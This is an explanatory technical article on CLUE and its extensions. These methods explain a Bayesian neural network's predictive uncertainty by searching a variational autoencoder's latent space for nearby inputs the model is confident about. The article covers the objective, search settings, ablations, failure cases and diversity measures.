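# Counterfactual explanations of model uncertainty: CLUE, δ-CLUE and their extensions

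## When to explain a model's uncertainty, and the ideas needed to do it

Machine-learning classifiers usually output a probability for each class, and for some inputs those probabilities are spread across classes. The input might be a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or a defendant whose record resembles those of both people who reoffended and people who did not. A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty shows how such an input would have to change for the model to be confident. Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) searches for the smallest change that would make the model certain while keeping the input similar to real data.

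*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the conviction lowered the uncertainty below the threshold for rejecting predictions. We can infer that these two entries together were enough to account for the model's uncertainty. The method makes no causal assumptions, so the result doesn't show what would happen to the woman if her record changed.

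Javier Antorán, Umang Bhatt, Tameem Adel, Adrian Weller and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, all then at the University of Cambridge, presented a first version of CLUE at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. In that version they looked only for a change that would leave the model "more confident". In the full paper, an oral presentation at ICLR 2021, they looked for one that would make it certain. Dan Ley, Bhatt and Weller then wrote two follow-up papers on producing many explanations: a 2021 workshop paper on δ-CLUE, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, which ML Anthology lists under the 2022 AAAI conference.

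### Measuring uncertainty and splitting it in two

CLUE requires a model whose uncertainty is a smooth function of the input, and Antorán and colleagues designed it mainly for Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). An ordinary neural network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas a BNN has a probability distribution over the weights because many different settings may fit the training data about equally well. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network of useful size, so the CLUE paper used samples from it, with 300 complete sets of weights for handwritten digits and 100 for each tabular dataset. To make a prediction, the BNN runs the input through the network with each sampled set of weights and averages the class probabilities.

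Predictive entropy measures how spread out that average is. With pₖ for the averaged probability of class k, it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693.

The same total entropy can arise in different ways. Suppose a BNN has just two weight samples, and for some input one gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693, but each sample's own entropy is only 0.325. The mean of the samples' entropies, here 0.325, is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The remaining 0.368 is the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the samples and equals the mutual information between the label and the weights. If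 both samples instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.693, but the samples agree, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In regression, where the model predicts a number, the total variance is the sum of the average of the samples' variances (aleatoric) and the variance of their means (epistemic).

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different remedies. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a breast-cancer classifier. If the clinical test that feeds the classifier is unreliable, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric, and data from more patients will not remove it, though a better test might. If the training data contain few young women, the classifier's uncertainty about them is epistemic, and collecting more of their records should reduce it. A user who sees only "0.693" cannot tell which situation applies.

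The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself an estimate and can be wrong. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, Antorán and colleagues found that their BNN's epistemic uncertainty grew only along the vertical axis, when it should have grown in every direction away from the data. They attributed this to assumptions built into the network and to the difficulty of sampling its weights. Such a model will therefore assign low epistemic uncertainty to some unfamiliar inputs, and methods that start from its uncertainty will miss them.

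### Explaining the prediction or explaining the uncertainty

CLUE was proposed with a rule for when to use it. If the model's uncertainty is below a rejection threshold, the user accepts the prediction and explains it with an existing feature-importance method, which scores each feature's contribution to the output. Two common ones are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features by a formula from game theory. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the user sets the prediction aside and explains the uncertainty with CLUE.

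Antorán and colleagues argue against explaining an uncertain prediction because it may well be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the input, such as the random initial weights or the order of the training data. An explanation would then give reasons for something close to an accident. This argument is strongest for epistemic uncertainty, where equally plausible networks disagree. It is weaker for a digit that lies halfway between a 4 and a 9, because every network might agree, with good reason, that the digit is ambiguous. Their second argument covers this case too. LIME and SHAP explain the score of one chosen class, and there is no obvious class to choose when several are about equally probable. These methods also can't identify a stroke that is missing from the image, because they score only what is there.

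In their experiments, Antorán and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold so that roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test points fell above it. For the ten digits, this meant an entropy of 0.5, against a maximum of 2.30. This is convenient for research, but a hospital would want the threshold to reflect the consequences of mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues describe how to do this with decision theory, using the example of a system that calls in a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 0.05 probability of being wrong. Such a system depends on calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies of error. An underconfident model would waste the doctor's time, but overconfidence is worse because the model's mistakes fall below the threshold and receive an ordinary explanation.

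The rule joins two strands of Bhatt's research, the first of which concerns how organisations use explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common technique, and the usual audience was the engineers who had built the model. Data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools wanted them for debugging, monitoring, transparency and audits. They did not list explaining uncertainty, but debugging comes close to it, because they wanted to know in which regions a model did badly and what further data to gather. Interviewees also complained that plausible counterfactuals were hard to find and that gradients did not necessarily "explain" anything to the people who received them. Both complaints are relevant to CLUE's design.

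The second strand holds that people affected by a model should be told how uncertain it is, as well as being given explanations. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that when a system hands a case to a human expert, knowing the model's uncertainty may help the expert decide. CLUE also shows the expert which parts of the input make the model uncertain. A doctor could then look again at an anomalous measurement, and a data scientist could notice that the uncertain cases are from the same age group.

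Bhatt has kept to the rule since, but his later work also considers who receives the explanation when choosing one, not only how confident the model is. His doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), presents CLUE and then an algorithm that learns which form of support, if any, helps a particular decision-maker on a particular input. In later slides with the same title, Bhatt still shows the two-branch flowchart and asks how explanations of uncertainty in natural language might improve trustworthiness.

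In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (July 2025), Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues propose a finer version of the rule and offer a partial test. When epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold any explanation and report only that the model lacks training. Otherwise they show a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and feature importance if it is low. On ten small public datasets of 150 to 596 examples each, they trained a classifier that labels a point by its seven nearest neighbours. As the counterfactual for each test point, they used the closest training example with a different label, and they recorded its distance. For SHAP, they measured instability, meaning how sharply the scores changed when the input shifted slightly. They then computed the rank correlations of counterfactual distance and SHAP instability with aleatoric uncertainty, using 100 random splits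 of the data for counterfactuals and five for SHAP, which is slow to run. The table gives the range of correlations across the ten datasets for three ways of estimating the uncertainty.

| Estimate of aleatoric uncertainty | Correlation with distance to the counterfactual | Correlation with SHAP instability, all test points | The same, without the 30% highest in epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
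| From nearest neighbours | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.31 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| From distances to class centres | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| From a random forest | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

The SHAP results moderately support half of the original rule. Feature-importance scores tend to be steadier where the classes are well separated, which is where Antorán and colleagues would use them. Leaving out the epistemically uncertain points strengthened the link between steadiness and class separation for most datasets under the first two estimates (from −0.31 to 0.52 on a wine dataset), but weakened it for five of the ten datasets under the random forest.

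The strong negative correlations in the first column are weaker evidence than they seem. Where classes overlap, an example of another class is bound to be nearby, and the estimate with the strongest correlations uses much the same neighbours as the counterfactual search. A short distance to the counterfactual also does not show that a person would find the explanation useful. These counterfactuals explain the model's decisions rather than its uncertainty, and the study tests neither CLUE nor a BNN.

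The two proposals disagree about how to handle epistemic uncertainty. Given an input unlike anything in the training data, Zhu and colleagues would report only that the model lacks knowledge about it, whereas CLUE returns the nearest realistic input about which the model is confident. The evidence for Zhu and colleagues' approach consists of rejection curves and two worked examples, one using glass samples and the other handwritten digits, in which an explanation of the decision made little sense. Those examples do not count against explaining the uncertainty, because such an explanation does not imply that the decision was sound.

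### Why the search needs a generative model

A counterfactual explanation usually describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. To find such an explanation, a program searches for the closest input that the model puts in a different class. CLUE also searches for a small change, but the change must lower the model's uncertainty, whatever the resulting class.

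The obvious way to lower a smooth quantity is to follow its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each feature. Stefan Depeweg and colleagues did something of this kind in 2017 with uncertainty sensitivity analysis, the only earlier method for interpreting uncertainty estimates that Antorán and colleagues knew of. For each feature i it averages the size of the gradient over N test points:

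Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |∂H(y|xₙ)/∂xₙ,ᵢ|

A large value means that small changes to feature i tend to change the uncertainty a lot. To explain a single input, one can take a step of size η against the gradient, from x₀ to x₀ − η∇H, and see what changed.

The gradient describes the uncertainty only near the input, because uncertainty is not linear in the inputs. This is true even for logistic regression, which many people regard as inherently interpretable. In their workshop paper, Antorán and colleagues point out that too large a step can raise the entropy it was meant to lower.

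The other problem is worse, and it comes from the number of dimensions. A greyscale digit in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Almost all combinations of 784 pixel values look like static, and the images that look like digits occupy a thin region among them called the data manifold. A gradient step changes the image in whatever direction lowers entropy fastest, and with 784 dimensions that direction very likely leads off the manifold, where training has done little to constrain the model's output. Antorán and colleagues show a digit after one such step. The model's entropy is low, but the image is speckled with noise, including in pixels that are black in every real example, so a person can't learn from it why the model was uncertain. Averaged over the whole test set, the sensitivity scores resemble white noise.

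CLUE avoids this by changing the image through a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same kind of data, instead of changing the pixels directly. The VAE's encoder compresses an input into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. For MNIST, the code has 20 numbers, whereas the image has 784 pixels. CLUE searches the space of these codes, called the latent space. It adjusts the 20 numbers, decodes them into an image, and measures the BNN's uncertainty on that image. Because the decoder has learned to produce digits, a small change to the code tends to close a loop or straighten a stem, and is much less likely to scatter specks over the background.

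This makes realistic results likely but doesn't guarantee them. Antorán and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional latent space and found that codes in the gaps between clusters of digits decoded into poor images. The BNN was uncertain about those images, so a search for low uncertainty tends to move out of the gaps. But the quality of the explanation is still limited by the images the VAE can generate.

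### Counterfactuals that avoid uncertainty

Some newer methods also combine counterfactuals with uncertainty but serve a different purpose. CONFEX (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, October 2025), for example, explains decisions rather than uncertainty. The user names a desired outcome, such as loan approval, and the method finds the nearest input that produces it with little uncertainty. It assesses that uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels and uses held-out data to make the set contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 98%. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if its set contains the desired label and no others.

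A first attempt, which used one cut-off for the whole input space, had a problem similar to the gradient's. The search found points that passed the test in areas with no data, where the conformal guarantee no longer held. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore compute the cut-off from held-out examples close to each candidate. Where there are few such examples, the prediction set grows and the candidate fails. This partly serves the same purpose as the VAE in CLUE, and it also provides an approximate local guarantee, which a VAE does not.

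Bilkhoo and colleagues mention CLUE among uncertainty-aware methods for generating counterfactuals, but CLUE and CONFEX serve different purposes. If a bank's model refuses an applicant with near certainty, CONFEX can show the applicant a dependable route to approval, while CLUE has almost no uncertainty to explain. For a borderline applicant, CLUE shows which details make the model uncertain. It may do so by returning an application that the model would refuse with confidence, because its standard setting doesn't favor any particular outcome.

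## Generating one explanation with CLUE

To explain an uncertain input with CLUE, the user needs a model with a differentiable uncertainty estimate, a trained VAE and a rejection threshold. The search follows the gradient of the uncertainty estimate, which rules out models such as random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. For regression, Antorán and colleagues used the standard deviation of the predicted value in place of entropy. The VAE learns from inputs alone, so a user with few labelled examples can still train a good one on unlabelled data. The search does not use the rejection threshold.

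The table gives the settings for the five datasets in the full paper. The fourth column is the weight on changes to the input, multiplied by the number of input dimensions.

| Dataset and what the model predicts | Uncertainty measure | Rejection threshold | λx × input dimensions | Length of the VAE's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, law students' academic performance | Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
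| COMPAS, reoffending | Entropy | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wine, quality score | Standard deviation | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Credit, default on a credit card | Entropy | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| MNIST, handwritten digit | Entropy | 0.5 | 25 | 20 |

### The objective

CLUE looks for the latent code z that minimises

L(z) = H(y|μθ(x|z)) + d(μθ(x|z), x₀)

Here x₀ is the original input, and μθ(x|z) is the input that the decoder produces from the code z, which serves as a candidate explanation. The first term, H, is the model's uncertainty about the candidate. The second is the candidate's distance from the original:

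d(x, x₀) = λx‖x − x₀‖₁ + λy dy(f(x), f(x₀))

‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the features. Antorán and colleagues chose it because it favours sparse explanations, in which few features change. A sum of squares would barely penalise small changes, so the search could spread them over the whole input. The other part, dy, compares the model's predictions for the two inputs, using cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression. The weights λx and λy determine how much each part counts. In the main experiments λy was zero, so no term penalised the explanation for leaving the original class.

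The conference poster by Antorán and colleagues has a minus sign before d in the CLUE objective, which would reward distance from the original. The plus sign in the paper is correct.

CLUE searches for an input that the model is certain about, but its objective doesn't guarantee one. It minimizes the sum of uncertainty and distance from the original input, so the search stops where lowering one term further would raise the other by more. The result's uncertainty can still be above the rejection threshold, so the user has to check it.

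### The search, step by step

1. The VAE's encoder turns x₀ into a code, z₀, which is the starting point.
2. The decoder turns the current code into a candidate input.
3. The BNN makes a prediction for the candidate, and the program computes its uncertainty.
4. The program adds the distance term to obtain L.
5. It then works back through the BNN and the decoder to find the gradient of L with respect to the code, and adjusts the code to lower L. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
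6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the stopping rule applies. The decoder then turns the final code into the CLUE.

For step 5, Antorán and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam is a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. The search runs for between three and 35 iterations, ending early if L falls by less than a hundredth of its starting value in each of three consecutive iterations. In the workshop version, the limits were five and 30 iterations.

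Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, so 35 iterations can move each number in the code by roughly 3.5. That is enough to cross much of the latent space, because the VAE's training pushes most codes to within about two units of zero. Antorán and colleagues found that the same settings worked on all their datasets, which they attribute to the shared range of codes and the scaling of the inputs. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) provide some independent support for these defaults in *CARLA*, a benchmark of methods for changing a model's decision. They searched for better CLUE settings and found none that shortened the distances while keeping the same success rate.

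Step 3 takes most of the computing time. With the 300 weight samples used for MNIST, a full search of 35 iterations takes 10,500 passes through the network. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports an average of 4.68 seconds per MNIST explanation on a CPU and identifies the BNN's uncertainty calculation as the bottleneck. Pawelczyk and colleagues needed 1.8 to 2.7 seconds per explanation for logistic regression and a small ordinary neural network on tabular data. A GPU can run the search for many inputs at once.

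Categorical features need special treatment because categories such as "felony" and "misdemeanour" have no intermediate values for a gradient to follow. CLUE represents a category as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0s for the others. It then uses a softmax straight-through estimator, which gives the BNN a definite category but treats the choice as a set of smoothly varying probabilities when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is biased, but Antorán and colleagues report that it works well in practice.

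Switching category changes two entries of the one-hot vector by 1 each, which adds 2 to the distance. Continuous features in the tabular datasets are standardized, so switching category adds as much distance as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations. This equivalence is a convention, and a user who thinks a change of charge matters more than a change in days served would have to reweight the distance.

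CLUE has no built-in way to hold a feature fixed, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note, so it may change a person's age, sex or race. Such a change can help explain the model's uncertainty, but it is useless as advice to that person.

### How much change a drop in entropy is worth

Antorán and colleagues chose λx separately for each dataset to make the two terms of L similar in size. The balance between the terms varies because the scale of the uncertainty depends on the targets and the amount of training data, while the distance grows with the number of input dimensions. They gave MNIST a much larger scaled weight than the other datasets because many of its pixels are always black.

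For MNIST, λx is 25/784, or about 0.032. Suppose a digit has an entropy of 1.5 and the search can lower it to 0.1. This reduction of 1.4 offsets at most 1.4/0.032, or about 44, units of total pixel change. If black is 0 and white is 1, that equals turning 44 of the 784 pixels from black to white, or changing 88 of them by half. Any larger change would give a higher L than leaving the digit alone. For a digit that starts at the threshold of 0.5 and ends at 0.1, the limit is only about 12.5 units.

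This calculation assumes that the decoder can reproduce the original digit exactly. If its reconstruction differs from the digit by 20 units, the search starts with a distance penalty of 0.64.

In *δ-CLUE*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) tested the effect of the weight λx on explanations for the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, keeping each search within a fixed distance of the starting code. Raising λx from zero to about 0.03 greatly shortened the distances from the originals, with a somewhat higher uncertainty that they considered acceptable. They also showed that sliding a digit sideways by as little as five pixels puts it far from the original under the distance measure, though a reader would see the same digit. The distance term therefore penalizes moving a misplaced stroke, even when that would be the most natural correction.

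### Displaying the result

The decoder never reproduces an input perfectly, so subtracting the original from the CLUE leaves faint differences all over the image. To suppress them, Antorán and colleagues display the signed square of each pixel's change:

ΔCLUE = |Δx| · Δx, where Δx = x_CLUE − x₀

A change of 0.1 appears as 0.01 and a change of 0.8 as 0.64, so a ratio of 8 to 1 becomes 64 to 1. The display keeps the sign of each change, so it can show added ink in red and removed ink in blue. Some other methods also encourage the highlighted pixels to form connected patches. CLUE does not, though Antorán and colleagues think doing so might help with photographs.

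For tabular data, the display converts each continuous value to its percentile in the training data and highlights a feature only if its value moves by at least 15 percentile points. A change from the 40th percentile to the 50th, for example, would not be highlighted. The display highlights every change in a categorical feature, whatever its effect on the uncertainty.

These rules affect only what the user sees. The BNN has low uncertainty on the complete CLUE, including the changes the display hides, so a user who applies only the highlighted changes to the original input may not get the same drop in uncertainty. This would be easy to test by making that edit and running the model again.

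A raw list of CLUE's changes to an input would be a poor explanation because many of them can be unnecessary. In the CARLA benchmark, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that CLUE and a similar VAE-based method kept the total size of the changes low but altered more features than the other methods in their group, probably because of imprecise reconstruction. On a credit dataset with 11 features, CLUE made an average of 9.4 changes that could each be reversed on its own without undoing a neural network's new decision. The benchmark used CLUE to change decisions, so this average doesn't measure how many changes were unnecessary for lowering uncertainty.

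### Starting point, VAE capacity and predicted class

Antorán and colleagues compared starting from the encoder's code with starting from zero, the centre of the latent space. The two starts gave indistinguishable results on LSAT, COMPAS and Wine. On Credit, the encoder start kept the explanations slightly closer to the originals. The difference was largest on MNIST, where both starts removed similar amounts of uncertainty but the encoder start made smaller changes.

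They suggest this is because the encoder's code is already near a minimum of the distance term. The uncertainty gradient may be too weak to move the search far from there, so only the most important parts of the image change. Starting from the encoder's code also suits inputs the model is already confident about, since the nearest confident input is the input itself. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces realistic images but has no encoder, could in principle replace the VAE, but the user would have to find another good starting point.

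The capacity of the VAE matters more. A VAE with too short a code tends to replace unusual features, which are often what made the model uncertain, with typical ones. In the experiments, low-capacity VAEs lowered the entropy of uncertain digits just by encoding and decoding them. The resulting CLUEs were digits that the BNN classified confidently, but some of the changes came from the VAE's limitations rather than the BNN's uncertainty. As capacity increased, reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty and CLUEs changed the digits less, while the final entropy stayed about the same.

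More complex data needs a longer code. In the workshop version, Antorán and colleagues reported that COMPAS reconstructions kept their uncertainty once the code had five or more numbers, and they used eight. The full paper lists only four for the same dataset, so its COMPAS explanations may include some reconstruction error, and users should check that setting before copying it.

The last ablation varies λy, which penalises changes in the prediction. Raising it reduced the share of explanations that the model put in a different class from the original. A small value also helped remove more uncertainty on LSAT, Wine and COMPAS, but a large one generally removed less. On COMPAS the predicted class never changed, whatever the value. Antorán and colleagues say this is because only age and prior convictions determine the class there, and CLUE alters only the other features. This conflicts with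 their own example of the woman over 45, in which the search removed a prior conviction.

On MNIST, with λy set to about 0.7, the BNN unexpectedly classified the altered digits more accurately than the originals, judged by the originals' true labels. This may be because the search tidied up badly written digits while the penalty kept the predictions close to the original ones. Antorán and colleagues did not see this effect on any other dataset, so it is weak grounds for using CLUE to correct predictions.

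Even without the penalty, most explanations may keep their class. Ley and colleagues ran CLUE on uncertain 4s from MNIST, whose entropy started above 1.5, and the BNN still labelled 87% of the results as 4s. JuliaTrustworthyAI, which provides a separate implementation in Julia, warns in its documentation that plain CLUE returns a more secure example of the same class. The warning is useful to anyone who wants to change a decision, but it describes a tendency, since the BNN labelled the other 13% of Ley and colleagues' results as other digits.

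The same documentation cautions that CLUE may work less well on models that are not BNNs. Antorán and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks on all five datasets and found that CLUE removed their uncertainty effectively, with larger changes for more uncertain inputs. But an ordinary network's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, so CLUE can't show where such a network lacks data.

### When a search fails

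The failure caused by a weak VAE is easy to miss, because the final entropy is low and the image looks realistic. The user can detect it by running the input through the encoder and decoder before searching, then comparing the model's entropy for the input and for its reconstruction. Suppose these are 1.2 and 0.3, and the finished CLUE has an entropy of 0.2. Reconstruction then accounts for 0.9 of the total drop of 1.0, and the search for only 0.1. Most of the highlighted changes would show what the VAE failed to reproduce. The user can fix this by training a VAE with a longer code or a larger network, and by using more unlabelled data if they have it.

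A bad starting point causes a more obvious failure, in which the uncertainty stays high. Antorán and colleagues show 55 searches, five for each of 11 uncertain digits, each starting from the encoder's code plus a little random noise. They point out two that did not lower the entropy significantly, which they attribute to the starting points. A search for a counterfactual for the woman in the COMPAS example also failed. It lowered her age bracket and changed her race, but the model's uncertainty stayed above the threshold.

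The gradient can also be uninformative where the search begins. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivative of the entropy with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is zero when p is 0.5. The entropy therefore gives the search no direction when the model considers the classes equally likely, although this is the input that most needs explaining. The gradient is nonzero slightly away from that point, and because Adam rescales small gradients, the search can still move at a reasonable speed if the distance term does not outweigh them.

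Related methods that search a VAE's latent space for a point that changes the classifier's decision have similar trouble. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) describe such searches as limited even on MNIST. They suspect that flat regions make the gradient noisy, and they train several classifiers in the latent space to estimate the gradient better. *LeapFactual* (2025) lists two weaknesses of these methods: gradients can vanish in the generative model or the classifier, and different classes occupy separate regions of the latent space. CLUE's BNN is uncertain about images from the gaps between those regions, so a search that begins inside one region may have to pass through higher uncertainty to reach another, and gradient descent tends to avoid such a path.

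If the entropy is still above the threshold when the search stops, the user can run it again from a slightly different code. Antorán and colleagues vary the starting code by adding random noise with a scale of 0.15 to the encoder's output. A new start can make the search more successful, and it can also lead to a different explanation.

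## Generating many explanations with δ-CLUE, ∇-CLUE and GLAM-CLUE

A single CLUE shows one way to remove a model's uncertainty about an input, but several different changes may work. Antorán and colleagues show four candidate explanations for the woman over 45 in the COMPAS example. One changes her charge and removes her prior conviction. Another keeps the charge and conviction but makes her a man aged 25 to 45. A third makes all four of these changes. Each of these three removes the uncertainty, but the fourth, which changes her age bracket and race, does not.

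The model is confident about a younger man with the same record as the woman, so its uncertainty about her comes from the combination of her record with her age and sex. Someone who saw only the change of charge and conviction might attribute the uncertainty to her record alone. A data scientist might then check how many older women with felony charges the training data contain. The failed candidate is some evidence that sex matters more than age, but it is inconclusive because it also changed her race.

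Antorán and colleagues found these explanations by restarting CLUE from randomly shifted codes (σ₀ = 0.15). Ley and colleagues point out that these restarts may explore only a small region, and that nothing stops a search from ending far from the original. The MNIST code has 20 numbers, so shifting each with a standard deviation of 0.15 moves the start by about 0.15 × √20, or 0.67. This distance varies little in 20 dimensions, so nearly all the searches would start between 0.45 and 0.9 from the encoder's code. With a longer code, the same noise would start them farther away.

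### δ-CLUE: searching inside a ball

δ-CLUE runs many searches and confines each one to a ball around z₀, the latent code of the original input:

‖z − z₀‖₂ ≤ δ

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two codes. The user chooses the radius δ and the number of searches. Each search can use CLUE's objective, but Ley and colleagues first used only its uncertainty term, because the ball already keeps the results fairly close to the original.

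The starting points need to be spread through the ball. In the scheme that worked best, each start lies in a random direction from z₀, at a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and δ. Ley and colleagues also tested starts spaced along the lines from z₀ towards the nearest confident training example of each class. They describe other schemes, including following the gradient that raises the probability of each class in turn, and shifting every number in the code by a random amount between −δ and δ, then discarding any start outside the ball. The last scheme is impractical for MNIST, because a 20-dimensional ball fills only about one forty-millionth of the cube around it.

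Whenever a step takes the code outside the ball, the program moves it back to the nearest point on the surface:

z ← z₀ + δ(z − z₀)/‖z − z₀‖₂

The algorithms printed in both δ-CLUE papers omit the first z₀, which puts the code at distance δ from the origin instead of from the original input. Suppose z₀ is (4, 0), δ is 2 and a step reaches (7, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the correct formula gives (4, 0) + 2 × (3, 4)/5 = (5.2, 1.6). The printed formula gives (1.2, 1.6), which is 3.2 from z₀ and outside the ball. The experiments probably used the correct formula, since the average distances Ley and colleagues plot are close to δ.

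When a search ends, δ-CLUE decodes the result and accepts it only if the model's uncertainty about it is below the rejection threshold. δ-CLUE may therefore return fewer explanations than the number of searches, or none. But unlike with CLUE, the user doesn't have to check whether the model is confident about each one.

Ley and colleagues tested the method on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, with δ from 0.5 to 3.5 and 100 searches per digit. A larger δ gave explanations with lower uncertainty, but farther from the original digit. With a small δ, the 100 results usually all belonged to one class, while a larger δ gave confident digits of several classes. In one example, turning an uncertain digit into a 2 removed more uncertainty for a given distance than turning it into a 4 or a 9.

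For small balls, nearly all the results lay on the surface, because the uncertainty usually keeps falling beyond the edge. Each step pushes the code outwards and the projection brings it back. The distance to the explanation then depends mostly on the user's choice of δ and is a poor measure of how far away the model becomes confident. Larger balls contain more local minima, so a search can stop before it reaches the surface. Ley and colleagues suggest using the distances from z₀ to its nearest neighbours in each class as a guide to δ, or showing explanations for several values. A suitable δ also depends on the VAE, because longer codes put more of the results on the surface.

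Running gradient descent from 100 random points in the ball gave much better explanations than decoding those points directly, though it took longer. Even 100 searches could miss some possibilities. For one digit, they found good 7s and 9s, but a good 2 appeared late and no 1s, 3s or 6s appeared.

Ley and colleagues also summarise a set of explanations as a distribution over classes. They give each explanation a score that combines uncertainty and distance, then weight each class by the inverse square of its lowest score. If the best 7 scores 0.5 and the best 9 scores 1, the weights are 4 and 1, which normalise to 80% and 20%. These percentages reflect how easily the search reached each class, and they haven't been tested as estimates of the probability that the digit is a 7 or a 9.

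### ∇-CLUE: rewarding difference

Many of δ-CLUE's searches end in nearly the same place. *Diverse and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, a 2021 workshop abstract that presents ∇-CLUE and GLAM-CLUE, describes many of the results as redundant. ∇-CLUE addresses this by searching for k explanations together and rewarding differences among them. It minimises

L(z₁, …, zₖ) = −λD · D(z₁, …, zₖ) + (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ)

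Here L(zᵢ) is the CLUE objective for one explanation, D measures the diversity of the set, and λD is the weight on diversity. Each step adjusts all k codes and moves any that have left the ball back into it. At the end, the program discards explanations whose uncertainty is above the threshold. When λD is zero, the method reduces to δ-CLUE.

For D, Ley and colleagues used the determinant of a table of similarities, a measure they took from work on determinantal point processes. The entry for explanations i and j is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between them, so it is 1 for identical explanations and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two explanations, the determinant is

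D = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

For two explanations, the determinant is 0 at a distance of 0, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Separating two near-duplicates therefore raises it much more than moving two already distinct explanations farther apart. In a larger set, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, however different the other explanations are.

The determinant also tends to shrink as the set grows. Three explanations at distance 1 from one another score 0.5, while two at the same distance score 0.75. Scores for sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and a weight λD that works for five explanations may not suit ten.

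Ley and colleagues also considered five other measures of diversity:

| Measure | What it calculates | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | The mean distance over all pairs of explanations | Its scale depends on the dataset |
| Coverage | The largest increase plus the largest decrease in each feature, averaged over the features | One all-black and one all-white image would get the maximum score |
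| Prediction coverage | The highest probability that any explanation receives for each class, averaged over the classes | A full score needs at least one explanation per class |
| Distinct labels | The fraction of classes that appear among the predictions | It cannot rise once every class has appeared |
| Entropy of labels | How evenly the predictions are spread across the classes | It is of little use when there are only two classes |

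None of these measures has been compared with people's judgements of diversity, a comparison Ley and colleagues suggest as future work. They also note that modes, the different forms within a class, matter in two-class problems such as loan default. They counted the modes of MNIST digits by hand.

In their main experiment, Ley and colleagues generated ten explanations for each of the eight most uncertain inputs in MNIST and in Credit. The ball's radius was 4 for MNIST and 1 for Credit. As they raised λD, the determinant and almost every other measure of diversity increased, which suggests that the method wasn't just exploiting a quirk of the determinant. Average uncertainty also increased, by an amount they considered small relative to the gain in diversity. ∇-CLUE needed fewer explanations than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity, but with only eight inputs per dataset, it is unclear how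 widely this holds. They call for repeated runs with different random seeds.

Spreading out the starting points before the search also increased diversity, but spreading them as far apart as the ball allowed could leave the final explanations more uncertain.

Ley and colleagues also describe a sequential version, which finds explanations one at a time and rewards each for differing from the earlier ones. The paper's formula adds λD · D to a loss that the search minimises, which would discourage diversity, so the sign should be negative. Ley and colleagues tested a variant that replaced the reward with a penalty of λD/d for each earlier explanation at distance d. With 100 explanations per digit and a ball of radius 4, raising λD reduced diversity and appeared to push the explanations towards the centre. Plain δ-CLUE did better in every respect, though they note that the comparison might differ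 for smaller sets of explanations.

### GLAM-CLUE: one shift for a whole group

δ-CLUE and ∇-CLUE need a new search for every uncertain input. GLAM-CLUE instead learns a single shift θ in latent space for a group of inputs, such as uncertain 4s. To explain a new member of the group, the program encodes it, adds θ to its code z and decodes z + θ. The shift also describes what separates the group's uncertain members from its confident ones.

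Writing g for the decoder, the training loss is

L(θ) = λθ‖θ‖₁ + (1/N) Σ_z min_x ‖g(z + θ) − x‖₂²

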